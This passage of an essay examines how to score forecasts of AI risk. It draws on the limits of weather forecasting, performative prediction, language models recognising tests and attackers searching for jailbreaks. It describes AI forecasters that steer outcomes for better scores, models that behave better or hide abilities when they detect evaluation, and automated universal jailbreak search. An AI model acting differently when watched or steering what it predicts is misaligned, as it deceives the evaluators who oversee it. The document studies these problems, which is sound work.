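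The two groups had different members, and some may not have known about the virology result, so the forecasters didn't necessarily contradict themselves. Still, a policymaker who had planned to act when a model passed the benchmark, because of the 1.5% figure, would want to know why the later group didn't give the same estimate. Asking the same people again once the condition is met would answer this.

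Parry and colleagues went back to 65 of their forecasters after the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median forecaster also expected that if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. A repeat would test these forecasts. It would also be the best way to find out whether the original result still holds, because the trial used models from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced several times.

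### Objections to publishing probabilities

A developer that writes its own questions can choose ones it is sure to get right. Paleka and colleagues describe a milder form of this bias on public forecasting sites, where the questions tend to be ones that interest keen forecasters. A developer could also keep uplift low in its own trial by recruiting people who use AI badly. Outsiders should therefore write the questions and run the trials.

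According to the METR post, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The post suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. To limit the expense, a developer could register a forecast of the trial result for every model it releases, and an outsider could pick at random which models to test. The developer would have to take every forecast seriously because any of them might be scored.

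Company lawyers may object that a published 2% chance of serious harm would look terrible in court if the harm occurred. A sealed forecast would reduce this worry. The company writes its forecast in a file and publishes a hash, a short code that software computes from the file's contents. When the company later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed. The file should include a long string of random characters. Otherwise, an outsider could discover the forecast early by computing the code for every probability from 0% to 100% and seeing which one matches.

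Sealing has its own problems. A company could seal ten different forecasts and open only the most accurate one, so an independent registrar should keep count and open them all on a fixed date. A court might still order the company to hand over the file. No one can use a sealed forecast to make decisions until it's opened, so sealing suits forecasts of trial results better than warnings about a model already in use.

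The objection about false precision is more serious. Nobody can justify the difference between a 0.2% and a 0.3% chance of an epidemic, and a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts of advanced AI to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of optimising around a single estimate. Righetti's ranges show this uncertainty well. The eleven reviewers who made their own estimates with the same model got similar medians of 0.1% before the rise and 0.6% after it.

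Ranges are easy to score when the forecast is of a quantity. If a developer gives a 90% range for the success rate in each of 20 trials, about 18 of the results should fall inside their ranges. For a yes-or-no event, a range such as 1–10% can't be scored until the forecaster picks one number within it. The forecaster can publish both the number and the range, using the range to show how far new evidence might move the estimate. A company that calls a risk "low" without giving a number is still guessing.

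Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, has published forecasts for common and extreme outcomes together. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored a set of predictions for 2025 and found them too optimistic about most benchmarks and far too low on AI companies' revenue. Cotra then gave ranges for several measurable quantities in 2026, along with a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by the end of the year. Readers can check the ordinary forecasts every year, but a single year can't test the 0.5% judgement.

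A company also can't decide what to do from a single probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies. The biology study did this. The median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% with AI safeguards that were harder to bypass and a legal requirement for synthetic DNA sellers to screen orders and customers.

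### What developers have published

In its simulated deployment of GPT-5.4, OpenAI published and scored numerical forecasts of everyday misbehaviour, but not of dangerous capabilities. The statements on capabilities and catastrophic risk quoted earlier from OpenAI and Anthropic contained no probabilities, and the checked forecasts in this section came from outsiders.

Developers could start with the trials they already run. If the system card for Claude Mythos Preview had included a forecast range that Anthropic's staff registered before the virology trial, readers could see whether the result had surprised the staff.

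## Where the comparison with weather breaks down

A record of scored forecasts is useful only if past accuracy is a guide to future accuracy. For weather it usually is, and anyone who applies the same methods to AI is assuming that the reasons carry over. There are six of them:

1. Events repeat, so forecasters soon have many results.
2. Conditions change slowly enough for old results to stay relevant.
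3. The forecast doesn't change the event.
4. Measuring the weather doesn't change it.
5. Nobody is searching for the worst case.
6. An independent theory can predict events that are missing from the data.

None of these holds as well for AI as for weather, but most of them still hold for some kinds of claim.

### Few releases, many conversations

A weather service can score thousands of forecasts a day, whereas the simulated deployments by Williams and colleagues covered only four model releases. An AI catastrophe might never happen, and if one did, the response might change AI development so much that the next forecast would concern a very different situation. Sarma and colleagues think forecasting AGI is less like weather forecasting than like early climate projection or pandemic planning, where events are too rare to give forecasters regular feedback.

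Everyday misbehaviour repeats because each release produces millions of conversations, but forecasts about the same release tend to share errors. Suppose a developer forecasts 20 behaviours for each of three releases, and the errors within a release have a correlation of 0.3. Those 60 forecasts give about as much information about the method's average error as 9 independent ones. Simulating more conversations would make the estimated rate of each behaviour more precise, but it would not add any releases.

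Some failures are so rare that they repeat only after release. Developers can build a record of these only by monitoring models that people are already using.

### Old results go out of date

The climate is changing too, warming by roughly a quarter of a degree Celsius per decade, which matters most for extremes. In the earlier example of a station where July temperatures average 25 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, a quarter of a degree of warming raises the chance of a day above 37 °C by about a fifth. Forecasters have to allow for this, but data from ten years ago are still useful.

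AI systems change much faster than the climate does. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released within a year. The tests also go out of date, whereas a rain gauge from 2020 still works. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, when researchers introduced it in 2020. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguishes them.

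Weather services cope with frequent new models by running hindcasts. AI developers can similarly rerun old models, but this helps with the next model only if the method makes similar errors on it. They can test this by working out a correction from three releases and applying it to a fourth. For example, if simulations had shown half the true rate of some behaviour three times running, the developer could double the fourth forecast and see whether that improved it. Even a correction that passed this test might fail after a large change in what models can do. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which all come from the GPT-5 series, are not evidence that the method would work after such a change.

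### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast has no effect on a storm, but a developer that forecasts misuse will probably add safeguards, which may prevent it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if decisions based on it influence the outcome. Police who patrol an area because of a crime forecast may deter the crime, while a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

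Forecasts of AI progress can also be self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was growing steadily. The industry adopted it as a schedule, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up.

Weather forecasts also change outcomes, because people evacuate. Meteorologists avoid most of this problem by scoring forecasts of wind rather than deaths. AI evaluators can likewise score forecasts of capabilities rather than harm, but this doesn't help with forecasts of misuse.

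Proper scoring rules may stop rewarding honesty when a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. The earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can't change the true probability. Suppose an incident has a 30% chance if the forecast is 0%, and for every 10 percentage points added to the forecast, the developer adds safeguards that cut the chance by 5 points.

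| Forecast | Chance of an incident after the developer responds | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.300 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 27.5% | 16.25% | 0.149 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.180 |

The only honest forecast is 20%, because no other forecast matches the chance that results from issuing it. But 27.5% gets the best expected score. Exaggerating the risk leads to more safeguards, which make the outcome easier to predict, and this more than makes up for the error in the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering, and this forecaster improved its expected score by steering the outcome.

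Here the steering at least makes people safer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a more worrying example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, because readers' reactions to each would make it correct. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

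Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper score fails to reward honesty in some situations where the forecast influences the outcome. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no events, they can design scores that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as they like, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. But these scores penalize errors at some probabilities far more than at others, which makes them impractical. No proper score can guarantee this closeness to honesty when there are three or more possible outcomes.

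Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation. Another option is to combine many forecasters so that none has much influence. Oesterheld and colleagues found that the forecast of a prediction market with many small traders would be close to honest.

A calibration check might not reveal that a forecaster is steering the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can do this and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the outcomes.

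### Forecasts that name the safeguards

A developer can remove much of this feedback by making the forecast conditional. For example, it could forecast that 2% of a red team's attacks will succeed with a filter running and 30% without it. If the developer then uses the filter, the 2% forecast still applies.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use Covid to show how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always keeps cases low. A forecast above 50% then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no single probability can be right. A pair of forecasts that predicts many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever the government does.

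This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated condition. It would fail if attackers read the forecast and concentrated on the model with the weakest filter, or if the developer also added safeguards that the forecast didn't mention.

Scoring conditional forecasts can still reward dishonesty. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the user takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. Suppose a company chooses between two safeguards this way, and safeguard A has a 50% chance of stopping an attack while safeguard B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the company to choose A and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives A a 20% chance leads the company to choose B, so the false forecast is never tested. That forecaster expects a penalty of only 0.19, because B's result is easier to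 predict.

Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The company can pay the forecaster according to how well its decision turns out, which rewards recommending A. Or it can subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was from the forecaster's score, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering the company towards an outcome that is easy to predict. Their estimate for the Brier score needs at least two results under each condition, which may be hard to get for rare events.

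In a closed test, evaluators can run the model with and without its safeguards, so every forecast gets a result. They can't do this for real misuse, because nobody should release a dangerous model without safeguards just to score a forecast.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave better if it recognises a test, whereas a hurricane doesn't weaken because a research aircraft flies into it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

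Williams and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-5.2 conversations, using separate copies of the model as detectors. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it might be in an alignment test.

| Source of the conversation | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
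| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.2% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its false alarms on real conversations came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

This is the best evidence so far that evaluators can avoid the problem for everyday behaviour, but it covers only the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 replayed conversations it had written itself. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations written by an older one, and it might detect the difference. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation looked depended partly on which model had written it, even after another model had rewritten the last few messages. The detector also judged whether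 a conversation was a test or real traffic, whereas a model with information about replays might check specifically for a replay.

### How much recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it behaves differently in the tests it recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real conversations and recognises 99% of tests. If it never misbehaves in a test it recognises, the measured rate will be 1 in 100,000. If it misbehaves only a tenth less often in those tests, the measured rate will be about 1 in 1,110, which is close enough to the real rate for most purposes.

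The evidence is mixed on which case is more realistic. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarises research in which the UK AI Security Institute and the company Goodfire found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

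Other researchers have found that recognising a test affects models' behaviour much less. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also describes an experiment in which changing models' awareness of tests made some safer and others less safe.

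Part of the disagreement may come from treating all tests alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied how the model Qwen3-32B responded to a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24–46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits. Averaging over both kinds of reasoning could hide large effects that offset each other.

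Evaluators also can't assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that, for each of six open-weight models, at least 93.9% of answers to an honesty test made no mention of being tested. Yet the models' internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. The paper also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often stated that it was being tested.

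A model that recognises a test can hide an ability but can't easily fake one, so recognition casts more doubt on reassuring results than on evidence of a capability. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also misbehave in a simulation because it recognises that nothing real is at stake, which makes evidence of bad behaviour less reliable than evidence of a capability.

### Attackers who search for failures

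Attackers look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards, whereas a storm's path doesn't depend on which levees are weak. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past the safeguards. A test of 1,000 random prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including one. An attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it and share it with others, who may then succeed almost every time. The one-in-a-million rate is a reasonable guide to what ordinary users will encounter, but it doesn't measure the risk from attackers.

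Attackers can also automate the search for prompts that get round a system's safeguards. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, even for the best-defended systems.

Attackers undermine the straight-line forecasts of the riskiest prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum showed that those forecasts can be far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt, and attackers have good reason to look for rare kinds.

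Attackers also react to the defences. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction, because deploying a model changes the inputs it receives. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on data collected after deploying the previous version stabilises under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. A slightly better filter could violate this condition by making attackers switch to a different kind of prompt.

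Developers can instead forecast how much effort an attack will take. For example, a developer might give a 5% chance that a named team with public tools will find a universal jailbreak within 200 hours. Anyone can score that forecast without a random sample of attacks. But a low probability would not mean the model was safe to release. If 50 outside teams worked independently and each had the same 5% chance, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded.

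The developer would also have to repeat the exercise, since attackers' tools improve and a published jailbreak can reduce the effort from 200 hours to a few seconds.

### Nothing yet plays the part of physics

In the experiment that removed strong cyclones from an AI weather model's training data, a physics-based model could have served as a check, because its equations don't depend on which storms are in the record. The two models aren't fully independent, since AI weather models learn from reanalyses, which are partly produced by physics-based models. But they work differently enough for a large disagreement to be a useful warning.

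Scaling laws are perhaps the closest thing AI has to an independent theory. They describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data, and Sarma and colleagues note that they have held over several orders of magnitude. But they come from fitting curves to the results of past training runs, and they predict a model's average error on text better than whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack. Extreme value theory is independent of any particular model, but evaluators can't use it to discover that a new kind of prompt exists.

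Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues trained simple probes to detect from this activity whether a prompt was a test. The probes did better than chance on all six models, but the correlation between their readings and the models' statements about being tested was always below 0.19. For four of the models, it was no better than for a probe pointed in a random direction. Yet pushing the internal activity in the direction the probe had found made the models mention tests more often, so the probe had found something that affects behaviour. No theory explains why the probe's readings differ from the models' statements, or which of the two an evaluator should believe.

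Sarma and colleagues suggest that researchers who forecast AGI may not yet agree on what counts as evidence, a state the historian Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic. If so, more data might not settle their disputes.

A second source of forecasts has to make different mistakes from the first, but it doesn't have to be a theory. Suppose two methods each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous models will get past both, but if they miss the same models, using both is no better than using one. Two graders built from similar language models may well fail on the same cases, while a trial with human participants and a probe of the model's internal activity probably share fewer errors.

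Evaluators could measure this overlap by planting faults. Researchers already build "model organisms", models trained to have a hidden goal or behaviour, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes. An evaluator could test 100 such models with two methods and count the faults that both miss. If each method missed 10 faults and 8 of them were the same, the second method would catch only 2 of the 10 that the first missed. The count would be weaker evidence about faults that arise by accident during training, because those may not resemble the planted ones.
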